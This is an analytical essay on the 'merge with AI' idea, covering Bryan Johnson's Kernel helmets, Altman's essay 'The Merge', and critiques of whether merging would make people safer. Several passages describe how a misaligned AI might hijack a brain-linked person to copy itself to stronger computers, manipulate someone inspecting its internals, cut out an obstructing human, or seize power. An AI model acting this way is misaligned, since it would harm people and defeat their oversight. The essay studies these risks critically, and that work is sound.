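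The AI argument may still have influenced this decision. A device that bridges one damaged connection would do little for a healthy person who wants to keep up with machines, while a general interface might do a lot. Johnson had told an industry conference in 2016 that he started Kernel "with the specific intent of advancing human intelligence". But a company focused only on disease could have chosen the same platform for the reasons he gave in the post, so the change of plan isn't strong evidence either way.

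### Staying relevant

Johnson kept talking about AI in interviews. In April 2017, in proto.life's *It’s On! The Race to Wire the Brain*, he worried that by 2027 machines might be "incredibly intelligent" and people less and less so by comparison. He pointed out that humans don't negotiate with cows or chickens about what happens to them, though he denied suggesting that AI was "coming to get us". A few months later, in Lawson's podcast interview *Hacking the Brain with Bryan Johnson*, he said he could not imagine humans being "relevant" in 2050 unless they had learned to read and write their neural code.

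Johnson made the case at greatest length in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews. He said that experts disagree about the shape of AI's growth curve, but everyone can see that it points up. He considered the human curve flat, because people understand more physics than they did 500 years ago but have the same proclivities and make the same mistakes. He therefore expected AI to surpass humans and to take many of their jobs along the way. He dismissed a universal basic income as "waving the white flag" and wanted "radical human improvement" instead, telling Ford that humans would go extinct without it.

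This argument is about rates of growth, so a one-time improvement from an implant would not be enough. Suppose a device made healthy people 37 percent better at everything, which is far more than Berger's results suggest. If AI doubled in ability every year, as Kurzweil assumed, it would cancel out that gain in about five and a half months. People would need upgrades that improved as fast as AI does, and the obvious candidate is AI itself. Johnson's argument therefore leads to something like Kurzweil's merger, in which the biological part of the mind matters less each year. It is hard to see how people would then keep their authorial power.

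Ford made the more practical objection that specialized machines will take over routine jobs however clever the workers are, and that an enhancement that made everyone somewhat smarter could still leave many people unable to compete. Johnson mostly sidestepped this, replying that people who start with such worries wrongly assume that humanity's position on the planet is secure.

Johnson told Ford that the idea of AI as the biggest threat was "just silly", and that AI was "the best thing since sliced bread". He worried more about people, who already have the weapons to destroy themselves and are bad at planning and cooperating. He therefore wanted enhancement to improve judgment and empathy as well as intelligence. When Ford asked him directly whether enhanced people would be better placed to control AI, Johnson praised Bostrom for his thoughtfulness and criticized Musk for fearmongering,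 but did not answer the question.

So Johnson presented merger more as a hedge than as a solution to alignment, a problem he showed little interest in. He told Lawson that humans have never been able to stop a technology, and his remark about cows resembles Musk's about house cats. But the disaster he wanted to guard against was usually human folly, and he saw AI as part of the remedy.

Johnson also talked a good deal about what might succeed humans. He told Ford that people needed to go "beyond humans", to "humanity 3.0 or 4.0", perhaps with ethics that nobody today would recognize. In a 2021 podcast interview, Fridman's *Bryan Johnson*, he said that people alive now might evolve into forms of consciousness "totally unrecognizable to us today", and that this should be the defining aspiration of intelligent life. He clearly welcomed that future, but he called it a possibility rather than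 a prediction.

### What the helmets measure

In 2017 Johnson told Lawson that an implanted chip was "the only way" to read and write neural code. He said devices outside the brain did not solve the problem he cared about, although some future technology might. By 2018 he was telling Ford that an implant was one option among many. By 2020 Kernel was building two helmets. Flux detected the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Flow used light, and Kernel's later products rely on it.

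Flow shines near-infrared laser light through the skull. The version Johnson demonstrated to Fridman had 52 modules, each with one laser and six sensors. Most of the light scatters or gets absorbed, but the sensors detect the few photons that come back out. Blood carrying oxygen absorbs the light differently from blood that has released it. Active neurons draw in fresh blood, so the returning light shows roughly which areas of the cortex have been busy. The timing also helps, because photons that return later have usually traveled deeper.

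Flow cannot join a mind to an AI, mainly because it only reads from the brain. An AI could use the data to learn something about the wearer, but it could not send anything back into the wearer's brain, so it could not become the kind of third layer Musk had in mind. The signal is also slow and blurry, which makes speech a better way to get a specific thought into a computer. Blood flow typically peaks about five seconds after neurons fire, enough time for someone speaking at 150 words per minute to say about 12 words, and each reading averages over enormous numbers of neurons.

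Johnson told Fridman that it makes more sense to think of brain interfaces as "a measurement system" than as a way to control things, such as a cursor, which is how people tend to see them. He compared Flow to the wearable on his wrist, from which he had learned not to eat close to bedtime. In one internal study, he and 13 coworkers did cognitive tasks while a prototype recorded their brain activity, and he found that his own impulse control tracked how well he had slept.

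He had also "fired" his mind from choosing his diet. He tracked more than 200 biomarkers, retested them every 90 days and generated his shopping list from the results. He hoped brain data would let him hand over other decisions in the same way, and he called this the "demotion" of his conscious mind. This counts as merging with technology only in the mildest sense, and it is an odd outcome for someone whose company had promised to expand people's authorial power.

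### Facebook and other companies

Facebook ran a brain-interface project over roughly the same period but never presented it as a defense against AI. Starting in 2017, it tried to build a device that would let people type by imagining the words, without surgery. The company wanted a new way to control augmented and virtual reality equipment that would be as fast as talking and as discreet as typing. Its target of 100 words a minute was slower than most people talk, so discretion was much of the appeal. Johnson told Ford that Facebook wanted more engagement from its users.

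Facebook's *BCI milestone* (2021) announced that the company was ending this research. Facebook had funded a team at the University of California, San Francisco, whose device let a man who had lost his speech after a series of strokes put words on a screen by trying to say them. The device required electrodes on the surface of his brain, and Facebook had no interest in selling implants. The company's own wearable prototype, intended as a fast input channel, used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygenation, much as Flow does. Although Facebook had far more money than Kernel and still believed in the long-term potential of such headsets, it switched to wristbands that pick up the signals traveling to the hand, because it could bring those to market sooner.

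Before Merge Labs and other newcomers of the mid-2020s, Kernel and Neuralink seem to have been the main startups arguing that people needed brain technology to compete with AI. Johnson told proto.life that, as far as he could tell, they were the only two with such ambitions and that level of funding. The Daily Herald's version of the launch story called his response to AI "uncommon". The other cognitive enhancement startups it named were Thync, which made a headset that sends mood-altering pulses to the brain, and Nootrobox, which sold chewable coffee. Neurotech Reports mentioned that Will Rosellini, the chief executive of the device maker Nexeon MedSystems, was reportedly a transhumanist who looked forward to people and machines melding into a new species, but this doesn't show that Nexeon used the argument about competing with AI to sell anything.

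### Money, staff and engineering

The amount Johnson reportedly put into Kernel has fallen by about half over the years. In 2016 he announced that he would commit $100 million, and in 2017 he told Lawson that he had "seeded the company" with that sum. In 2021 he told Fridman that he had funded the first $53 million. A news report from that year, reposted as Newsio's *Kernel Helmet That Is Claimed to Read Human Mind Starts Shipping*, put the total raised at about $110 million, half of it his own money. In its fall newsletter, Kernel (2025) gave his contribution as $50 million. The most likely explanation is that the $100 million was a pledge and that other investors eventually supplied the second half. This fits the totals well, but not what he told Lawson.

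Outside investors were slow to come in, and most of the money that the AI argument demonstrably attracted was Johnson's own. He said he spoke to 228 investors for the first round, and one said yes. They wanted to know the device's "killer app", the use that would make people buy it, and a warning about humanity's relevance in 2050 did not answer that question. Johnson had told Lawson that neither governments nor venture capital firms would pay for this kind of work.

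The argument seems to have worked better on staff. Johnson told Lawson that he had been nervous about the launch and had given the Washington Post a "very safe" account about fixing what is broken in the brain. The Post story opens with keeping up with the machines, so he must have been less careful than he remembered. In private, he was telling recruits that this was the most critical thing the species could work on. He said that the people who joined agreed, and that some had thought so for a while. "We're now recruiting based upon the story," he said. There is only his word for this, and neuroscientists might also have joined because the laboratory was well funded.

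The AI argument is much harder to find in the engineering. Berger had designed the memory implant for people with dementia and brain injuries long before Johnson called him. The general interface of 2017 fits the argument, but it fits the medical case equally well. The helmets fit the argument badly, because someone who believed that people must read and write neural code to stay relevant would want more access to the brain, and the helmets gave Kernel less.

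At an industry conference in 2020, Johnson said that his largest change of opinion in four years concerned noninvasive technology (Neurotech Reports, *Neurotech for the Rest of Us*, 2020). He had not expected Kernel to build it, but now thought it was the right decision for the company "at this point in time". He told Ford that "the key in this game" was to create a profitable business and that implants would take longer. He told Fridman that when he started Kernel, nobody knew how to build a brain interface that could become mainstream. He planned to make one cheap and comfortable enough for many people to wear, and to let them discover its uses. At the 2020 conference the initial price was $5,000, and he expected to get the cost well under $1,000, but the helmets that shipped in 2021 cost $50,000.

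A sympathetic reader could see this as a slower route to the original goal. If all of humanity has to keep up with AI, a product that requires brain surgery won't be enough, and data from millions of helmets might teach engineers how to build something better. Neurotech Reports took roughly this view, writing that Kernel's short-term tactics had changed but Johnson's lofty goal had not. But measuring blood oxygen was still a long way from writing neural code.

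By 2025 Kernel had stopped presenting itself as a way to keep up with AI. In its newsletter, the company cites its "early decision" to go noninvasive, though it spent its first year or two on invasive technology, and promises "no sci-fi fantasies". It mentions AI mainly as something its customers can train on brain data. Its new products, both intended for wellness and longevity clinics, are a Brain Age Tracker, which five clinics were offering to their clients, and a 30-minute Cognition Tracker, which combines a person's test performance with readings from Flow and from electrodes on the scalp. The Cognition Tracker's score is adjusted for age, so customers can see how they compare with other people their age. Kernel was also running trials on mild cognitive impairment and on predicting how patients respond to treatment for depression.

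## December 2017: Sam Altman's essay "The Merge"

In December 2017, Altman published *The Merge*, an essay of about 600 words arguing that humans will come into conflict with AI unless the two join together. He wrote it at the invitation of Medium, a publishing site, and then copied it to his own blog. Unlike Musk and Johnson, Altman had not founded a company to build brain interfaces, and his essay barely mentions the brain.

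Altman's two jobs gave him a large audience in Silicon Valley. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) lists him as president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young startups, and co-chairman of OpenAI, which then had close to 40 employees. He had been worried about AI since before OpenAI existed. In two 2015 blog posts, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and proposed regulation in response.

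By October 2016 Altman was talking about merger, in a New Yorker profile by Tad Friend. The profile was titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online, according to Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile 2026 essay in Truthdig, quotes his remarks on merger. Altman told Friend that the merge had already begun and was "our best scenario". He said any future without one would involve conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He also said he would "love" the "full-on-crazy version", in which people would upload their brains to the cloud.

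### The two-species argument

The 2017 essay turns these remarks into an argument, which runs as follows once the unstated steps are filled in:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will build AI that is smarter than people. Altman thought that science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow.
2. Humans and AI will both want to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond".
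3. Only one species can be dominant.
4. Two species that want the same thing will come into conflict if only one of them can have it.
5. A single team, whose members all care about one another's well-being, would avoid that conflict.
6. Merging with AI would create such a team.
7. So a merge is "probably our best-case scenario".

Altman's conclusion depends on the claims that an AI would want to dominate others and that merging would make it care about people. He argued for neither claim and seems to have found both obvious.

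The only alternative Altman described is that humans become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of the evolutionary tree. The phrase comes from Musk, who, like Altman, used it for an outcome he wanted to avoid. According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, Musk tweeted on August 3, 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was increasingly probable. The Christian Science Monitor quoted the tweet in a news story that month.

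Altman expected all this to happen sooner than most people thought. Most guesses he heard in Silicon Valley for the year of the merge fell between 2025 and 2075. His biggest surprise at OpenAI had been how closely AI breakthroughs followed increases in computing power. He wrote that hardware was improving exponentially, that the number of smart people working on AI was growing exponentially too, and that "double exponential functions get away from you fast".

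The mathematics here is a bit off, because multiplying two exponential trends gives a steeper exponential, not a double exponential. If computing power and the number of researchers both doubled every year, their product would quadruple every year and reach about a million times its starting value after ten years. In a true double exponential, the exponent grows exponentially, as in the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, which after ten years of growth would reach a number with more than 300 digits. Altman may just have meant "very fast". He also mentioned a feedback loop in which AI helps to design better chips that then run better AI, which could make growth faster than exponential.

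### When rivals need not fight

Altman's premise that AI will want to dominate looks like his weakest, but there is a decent argument for it that he didn't use. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, which AI researchers call instrumental convergence. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to sell shoes might both try to control the world's computers. Humans and AI could therefore compete for the same resources even if their goals were quite different.

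The inference from competition to conflict is weaker. If two parties want something only one can have, at least one will be disappointed, but disappointed parties often settle. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applied a standard model from the study of war to this question. In the model, two sides bargain over a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the fighting destroys part of it.

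Suppose humans would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake. By fighting, humans can expect to get 24 percent of the original total (0.3 × 0.8) and the AI can expect 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8). Those shares add up to only 80 percent, so any deal that gives humans between 24 and 44 percent is better for both sides than war. The two sides could divide the land, energy and computing power that make first place worth having, even if, as Altman could object, two species can't share first place itself.

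Goldstein nonetheless thought that war between humans and AI was a serious risk, for reasons that help Altman's case. A deal is hard to reach if the two sides disagree about who would win, and AI abilities are unusually difficult to measure. A deal is also hard to trust when one side is getting stronger. An invented example shows why:

- There is one pot this year and an equal one next year. A war this year would decide who gets both, and would destroy a fifth of each.
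- Humans would have an 80 percent chance of winning this year, but only a 10 percent chance next year.
- If humans attack now, they can expect 1.28 pots (0.8 × 0.8 × 2).
- If they wait, the AI could give them this year's entire pot and then hold them to 0.08 of next year's (0.1 × 0.8), for a total of 1.08.

So humans attack, even though peace would leave two whole pots to share and the AI would promise them more. They attack because nothing would make the AI keep that promise once it was stronger.

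Goldstein's remedies were to measure AI abilities better, cap their growth, and let AI systems take part in democratic politics, none of which involves merging. Salib and Goldstein (2026) proposed giving AIs basic legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and own property, so that humans and AIs would both have more to gain from trade than from violence. They acknowledged that this is "not a panacea". Still, the proposals show that Altman moved too quickly from "there will be two species" to "there will be a fight".

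Goldstein's model only covers AI about as powerful as humanity, whereas Altman was thinking of AI that was far more powerful. Goldstein set that case aside because such an AI would have no more need to bargain with humans than people have to bargain with ants. Mohseni (2026) took it up in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, starting from the point that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks broke down. For humans, that could be less than they had before AI, so even a peaceful deal could leave them worse off.

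In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only if it needs their cooperation or they could retaliate against it. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, then under the formula Mohseni uses for computations, humans need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before. The AI will accept this only if losing their cooperation and facing their retaliation would together take away more than a fifth of its possible output. Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI improves. Once it is gone, humans keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares about them.

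A little care for humans might not be enough. Mohseni measures care as the weight, from 0 to 1, that an AI gives to human well-being relative to its own goal. If humans still need a fifth of all resources, an AI that could get 10 units of what it wants from all the resources must give human well-being a weight of at least 0.76. For an AI that could get 100 units, the minimum is 0.97. These numbers depend on the choice of units, and Mohseni acknowledges that the minimum would stop rising if the AI wanted only a limited amount or if human productivity rose equally fast.

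An AI with its own aims can thus coexist with humans if it has no use for anything they have, or if they have enough leverage to make a deal worthwhile and both sides can trust the deal. Otherwise, the AI has to care about them. Altman's team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else" would meet that last condition, but a merge might not produce such a team.

### Conflict inside the team

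People are safe with an AI that cares enough about them, whether or not they merge with it. Connecting someone's brain to an AI that doesn't care enough could easily make things worse. Merging therefore adds protection only if it makes the AI care, or at least behave as though it did. The blogger Alex Hudson raised this problem in a reply to the essay on December 7, 2017, pointing out that Altman's idea "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them".

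One could fill the gap by assuming that merged partners share a fate, but a merger need not protect the weaker partner once it is dispensable. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that merged very thoroughly with their hosts. Mohseni notes that most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus over time, which put the host in control. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do what it had needed them for.

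Another possibility is that the AI would adopt the person's motives. Strad, a newcomer to AI safety who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained more clearly than Altman did that if AI were part of us, its motives might be tied to ours more firmly than if we had programmed them in. But Strad also wondered whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone control over it. The person could instead come to want whatever the AI wanted, which would also end the conflict, but few people would consider that a good outcome.

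A merged person could also have the same conflict internally. In their September 2016 interview, Musk conceded that the cortex and the limbic system occasionally "may disagree", and Altman replied that "generally it works pretty well". That is true, but those two systems evolved together in the same body and die together. There is less reason to expect a brain to work as well with a much more capable machine that a company recently built.

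A more worrying example in the essay is Altman's own internet use. He wrote that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do" and had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made an effort to fight it. In a footnote, he said that he was angry and unhappy more often and could "wistfully remember" having an attention span. He presented the power of these algorithms as evidence that the merge had already started. If he was right, the merge was already often leading him to do things he was trying to resist.

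Uploading would go furthest toward making humans and AI a single species, but sharing a species doesn't prevent conflict, since humans often fight one another.

### Electrodes or a chatbot

Altman's examples of a merge ranged from putting electrodes into people's brains to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He also counted phones that direct what people do, social media feeds that determine how they feel and search engines that determine what they think. Together with the uploading he had described to the New Yorker, these examples cover nearly every way a person could be involved with a computer.

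Hudson objected that using a tool, or even deferring to it, isn't merging. He could measure a gap more accurately with a laser than with a tape, but the laser was still a tool. If using tools counted, he wrote, the merge had already started in crows. He proposed watching instead for machines that discovered new materials, improved their own algorithms or designed their own manufacturing methods without human involvement. These are sensible things to watch for, but they would mostly show that machines depend less on people, which is nearly the opposite of a merge.

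The different forms would need very different things to go right before they gave Altman his single team.

| Form of merge | What it would take to avoid the conflict |
|---|---|
| Phones, feeds and search engines | The algorithms would have to serve their users' interests. Altman says they optimize for what their creators tell them to. |
| Close friendship with a chatbot | The chatbot would have to care about the user in return, and so would more powerful AI systems that are nobody's friend. |
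| Electrodes in the brain | The AI at the other end of the connection would have to share the person's aims or be under their control. |
| Uploaded minds | Uploaded people would have to keep up with AIs that had never been human, and get along with them. |

In every row, the hard part is getting an AI to have the right aims, or getting someone to control it. This is the alignment problem, which Altman's essay never mentions. The form of the merge affects whose AI has to be aligned and how closely it is attached to them, but a person could meet all of these conditions with a chatbot on a laptop or fail all of them with electrodes implanted in their brain.

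Altman's definition of the merge is too broad to serve as a safety plan, which has to tell people what to do and let them find out whether it worked. His claim that the merge has begun is plausible if phones count. His claim that a merge would prevent a struggle for dominance is plausible, if at all, only for something much closer to a shared mind. Together the claims make the merge sound both practical and valuable, but they describe different things.

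Many people have since tried something like the chatbot version of the merge. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72 percent of American teenagers used AI for companionship, and a figure of 30 million users for the companionship app Replika. By Altman's definition, many of these people have begun to merge. Torres thinks these friendships are bad for them, but even if they are good, it is hard to see how a teenager's attachment to Replika makes a future superintelligence less likely to seize power.

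Sympathetic readers have stretched the word "merge" even further. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 newsletter essay in favor of the merge, traces the fusion of people and technology back to writing and counts a pair of noise-filtering earphones as an example. The essay is mainly about how people will cope with the flood of information and complexity that AI produces, and it treats hostile AI as the wrong thing to worry about. A loose definition does little harm there, because anything that helps people cope is worth having, but Altman's two-species argument needs a much stricter one.

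Altman wrote that humanity still had to "figure out what a successful merge looks like". This implies that a merge can fail, and that he didn't know how to make one succeed. The essay works better as a request for others to start on the problem than as an answer to it. He ended by asking the world to take the matter "a lot more seriously now", since worldwide coordination is slow and "we need it for this".

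Altman didn't say what the world should coordinate on. It could be access to the technology, safety standards, or an agreement that nobody builds superhuman AI until a merge is ready. The last would conflict with his view that progress "probably cannot be stopped", though his reason for that view, that whatever physics permits happens *eventually*, leaves room for delay. A world that could cooperate well enough to manage a merge could perhaps also slow AI down, which is closer to what he had wanted in 2015.

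### No mention of bandwidth

Musk and Altman both recommended merging with AI, but for different reasons. Musk thought AI was dangerous because a slow connection kept it separate from people, so a fast enough connection would make it part of them. Altman had agreed in 2016 that humans are "so slow", but his essay doesn't mention the speed of the connection. It lists friendship with a chatbot alongside electrodes as one way to merge. That friendship would still rely on the thumbs and keyboards Musk complained about, so on his theory it would do almost nothing for anyone's safety.

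Musk's version is easier to criticize because it is more specific. Engineers can measure bits per second, and a skeptic can ask whether a million times as many bits would change an AI's goals. Altman offered no mechanism that anyone could test this way. But his argument doesn't depend on brain surgery, so Neuralink's complete failure wouldn't refute it.

They also pictured the merged world differently. Musk wanted billions of human–AI pairs that would hold one another in check, which could work even if many were selfish. Altman described a team with no such checks, so it would depend on every member caring about the rest. He didn't discuss what would happen if some members cared less or if some people never joined.

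### What Altman was hoping for

In the essay, Altman frames merger as a solution. He argues that separate interests cause the danger and that becoming "one team" removes it. He made a similar point more bluntly to the New Yorker, saying that every future without a merge involves conflict.

Other passages sound like a hedge. Altman thought superhuman AI was coming whatever anyone did, called a merge only "probably" the best case, and admitted that nobody had yet worked out what a successful one would be. "Best-case" is also an odd phrase for a safety measure, because it describes what happens if things go well and gives little indication of how likely that is or what to do if they don't.

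The evidence for succession comes partly from the essay, where Altman wrote that humans "will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", and partly from what he said and did elsewhere. In March 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* reported that he was one of 25 people on the waiting list of Nectome, a startup that Y Combinator had backed. Nectome planned to embalm the brains of terminally ill customers, killing them in the process, and to preserve the brains well enough for later scientists to turn them into software. Altman, who was fairly confident that the technology would arrive before he died, told the magazine, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud."

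The $10,000 deposit, together with "I'd love that", shows that Altman was comfortable with at least some digital descendants, including a digital version of himself. But the deposit's significance is limited, because it was refundable, Nectome had nothing to sell yet, and an upload made after death does nothing to protect a living person from AI. In the essay, Altman treats humans fading away as the outcome to avoid and the merge as the alternative, though critics later read it as a case for replacing humanity. He leaves open how much of a human would remain in a successful merge.

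On balance, "solution" fits the essay best, though Altman was describing one he hoped someone would find. The two-species argument makes little sense as a hedge. If merging only reduced the chance of a fight, he would have had to compare it with other ways of doing so, such as alignment research, regulation or bargaining, and he didn't discuss any of them. He found succession attractive, but his argument doesn't rely on it. He said less about merger over the next few years, while OpenAI built the chatbots, but in 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly".

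## 2017 to 2021: would merging make anyone safer?

By the end of 2017 Musk and Altman had both argued that merging with AI would make people safer, but neither had explained in much detail how. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2021) describes asking on the forum LessWrong and in an AI group's chat channel for a text that laid out the case, and receiving some useful arguments but no such text. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Urban's essay on Neuralink was the best argument he had seen, though it hadn't convinced him. niplav read it and wasn't convinced either, and worried that someone had built a whole company on a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success".

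Critics therefore had to reconstruct parts of the argument themselves. Most attacked only one part of it, so some objections weaken the argument much more than others.

### Whether anyone could build it in time

Antonio Regalado complained in MIT Technology Review in 2017 that Musk had described a goal and a date without saying how he would get there. His best evidence was NeuroPace, a company that started in 1997 to develop an implant that detects and interrupts epileptic seizures. Regulators took until 16 years after that to approve the implant, even though it treats a serious illness for which brain surgery is already common. On the same schedule, Neuralink would get its first medical approval in 2032, five years after the latest date in Musk's forecast for people without disabilities.

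Brain implants are much harder to justify for healthy people, because opening anyone's skull puts their life at risk. Regalado's magazine knew of only one healthy person who had ever received one, a scientist who experimented on himself in Central America and suffered life-threatening complications. Existing devices also performed modestly. The record for typing by brain signals was 8 words a minute, about a quarter as fast as ordinary thumb typing, and reaching it had taken a decade of work with electrodes inside the brains of paralyzed volunteers.

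Musk's plan also needed billions of users. Surgical robots that performed a million operations a day would take almost three years to reach a billion people and 22 years to reach eight billion.

Regalado didn't claim that the technology was impossible, and several people told him that Musk's money and determination might be what the field needed. He also conceded that a device can work well with only partial signals if a computer fills in the rest. For example, a computer can already control how a robotic arm moves, so the user only has to indicate where it should go.

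In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the two main obstacles to merging were connecting and powering a device inside the brain and knowing where to connect it, since scientists understand almost nothing about how neurons implement higher thought. He wasn't convinced that either was impossible to overcome. The brain had learned by itself to use robot arms and cochlear implants, though researchers once assumed that they would first have to decode how the brain controls the arm and how the ear analyzes sound. Russell thought engineers might one day add memory, or a link to a computer, without understanding how it worked.

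This is encouraging, but people learn to control a robot arm with their brains because they can see when it misses the cup. Someone connected to a superintelligence would often be unable to tell whether its contribution was a mistake.

Regalado's objection is mostly about timing, so it weakens the case for merging as a hedge more than the case for merging as a solution. If a finished merger would make AI safe, it would in principle still do so even in 2080. But a hedge has to be in place before the thing it protects against, and Musk accepted this when he said superintelligence shouldn't come too far ahead of the interface.

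### Influence in both directions

Even if the engineering works and arrives in time, an interface that lets an AI send useful thoughts into someone's brain also lets it send harmful ones. According to niplav, a misaligned AI with write access to a person's nervous system could more easily hijack the person and use them to start further copies of itself on more powerful computers. Restricting the AI to a few bits and a few brain regions would make the connection less useful, and might still fail because the brain isn't neatly divided into modules. People have had a lot of practice resisting other people's attempts to manipulate them through speech, but none resisting an adversary that stimulates their neurons.

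Musk wanted the AI's contributions to feel like the user's own thoughts, which makes this worse. People who read bad advice on a screen can ask where it came from and what its source stands to gain, but they have no reason to ask if they experience the advice as their own idea. Regalado's sympathetic version of the plan, a tool that completes thoughts much as Google completes searches, has the same weakness. The adversary could also be human. Interviewed by Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that without legal safeguards brain implants would give dictatorships "the ultimate mind control device".

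The best answer is to let the device read from the brain but never write to it. The user would send thoughts to the computer through the device and read its replies on a screen. niplav agrees that this would prevent a direct takeover, although the AI would still learn about human psychology faster. A read-only device would also address most of Musk's complaint about bandwidth, since he thought people were slow at sending information to computers but already took in plenty through their eyes.

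A read-only device doesn't prevent all manipulation, however. In one of niplav's scenarios, a person monitors an AI's internal workings, and the AI alters itself so that the display shows something manipulative, such as apparent evidence that it is suffering. This could happen to anyone inspecting an AI, with or without an implant. A read-only link also wouldn't create the third layer, because the AI would remain something the user consults.

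Either kind of link could still leave the person without control. Russell made this point about human–AI teams, which companies were then promoting as a reason not to worry. A team fails if its members have conflicting objectives, so proposing teams draws attention to the alignment problem, but he noted that doing so "is not the same as solving it". He described merger as teaming "taken to its extreme", and it has the same problem.

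niplav goes further. A person who can interfere with a misaligned AI's plans is an obstacle to them, so the AI has an incentive to cut that person out. Merging therefore helps only if the AI is already aligned, or if it isn't the sort of system that pursues a goal as far as it can. niplav assumes that dangerous AI would be of that sort, which is a substantial assumption, and a less single-minded AI might leave its human partner some influence.

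In his Wait But Why account, Urban described another way merging might make people safer. He thought that if AI power were spread over millions of people, the AIs' goals would vary widely, so humanity would be less likely to lose control of all of them at once. This works only if the AIs really do differ. If most people connect to copies of a few companies' models, hundreds of millions of human–AI pairs could share the same flaw, and they couldn't be relied on to restrain one another.

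### What the cortex and limbic system share

Musk's main reason for optimism was that everyone already has a clever system, the cortex, that serves a simpler one, the limbic system, without conflict. niplav calls the comparison "leaky" because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimizer with different goals from the cortex. This reverses the roles, since Musk compared the AI to the cortex. But the objection still holds when the roles are corrected, because the cortex, though more capable, was never an independent agent that joined up with a limbic system.

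According to Urban, the limbic system developed in early mammals and the neocortex came later, in animals that already had hunger, fear and attachment. Neuroscientists consider this layered story too simple, but the argument depends only on the two systems' long shared evolutionary history. Animals whose cortex steered them away from food or mates tended to leave fewer descendants, and this selection continued for tens of millions of years. A company can't put an AI through anything comparable in a few months of training.

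The cortex also depends on the same heart and lungs as the limbic system. But Urban described the third layer as a link to a "cloud-based customized AI system", so the AI would run in a data center and could keep operating if its user died.

The cortex and the limbic system have much in common, but the cortex sometimes overrules the older drives completely. People take vows of celibacy, and hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. If people related to AI as the limbic system relates to the cortex, they would usually get what they wanted, but the AI would occasionally override even their drive to survive, for a cause they couldn't understand.

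Engineers can choose an AI's goals, which evolution never could, so a defender of Musk could reply that shared ancestry is only one way to make a capable system serve a simpler one. But alignment researchers are already trying to choose those goals without implants. As niplav remarks, using a brain interface to align an AI that is already aligned is trivial.

### The slow part of the pair

Even if the AI in the pair is perfectly loyal, the pair still has to live alongside other AIs, including some with no human attached. While AI is weaker than people at a task, niplav argues, the machine limits what the pair can do, but once AI is stronger, the human becomes the limit, because the human thinks more slowly and needs the AI to translate its unfamiliar concepts into human ones. AI-only systems could then outcompete the pair.

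Chess provides a test of this. In 1998, the year after he lost to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player used a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. For some years, a good team of people and computers could beat a computer playing alone, because people could spot long-term plans that the programs missed.

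In human–computer chess teams, only the computer kept improving. In December 2017, the month of Altman's essay, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had taught itself chess in hours and then beaten Stockfish, one of the strongest programs in the world. By the end of the decade, a person who overruled the best programs was usually making a mistake. The teams' advantage had lasted roughly 15 to 20 years. Faster communication wouldn't have extended it by much, because the players already had plenty of time to tell the computer what they thought.

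A hypothetical job shows how much the slow part delays the whole. In it, 1 percent of the work requires a human and an AI can do the rest. Speeds are relative to an unaided person doing the whole job, and the last column assumes an implant that makes the human ten times as fast.

| Speed of the AI | AI alone | Pair without an implant | Pair with the implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human | 1,000 | 91 | 503 |
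| 1,000,000 times human | 1,000,000 | 100 | 999 |

With the slower AI, the implant makes the pair more than five times as fast, though still only half as fast as the AI alone. With the faster AI, the pair is a thousand times slower than its competitor. niplav similarly argues that if an interface doubles a person's ability to supervise an AI, the benefit disappears once the AI doubles in ability. Even a thousandfold improvement would last for only ten doublings.

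The slowness may also lie in the brain more than in the connection. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behavior conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses gather about a billion. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* relates this estimate to Musk's worry about bandwidth. If people make choices at 10 bits per second, an implant that could carry a million would leave 99.999 percent of its capacity unused. Paradromics, which makes implants and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* that this conclusion assumes 10 bits per second captures everything. The estimate may not capture a vivid mental image, but it does measure choices, and steering an AI consists mainly of making choices.

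The best reply to the chess example is that the rules of chess define winning, so the players don't have to. Outside chess, somebody has to say what the AI is for, and perhaps only a person can. That person could do so while taking part in very few steps. If only one step in 10,000 needed a human, the pair in the first row of the table would reach about 910 times human speed without any implant, almost as fast as the AI alone.

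This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of AI but a weak one for merging with it. niplav notes that someone at a keyboard can probably do everything that someone with an implant can, such as rating an AI's proposals or inspecting its workings, only more slowly. If the human only has to make a few important choices, the slowness hardly matters.

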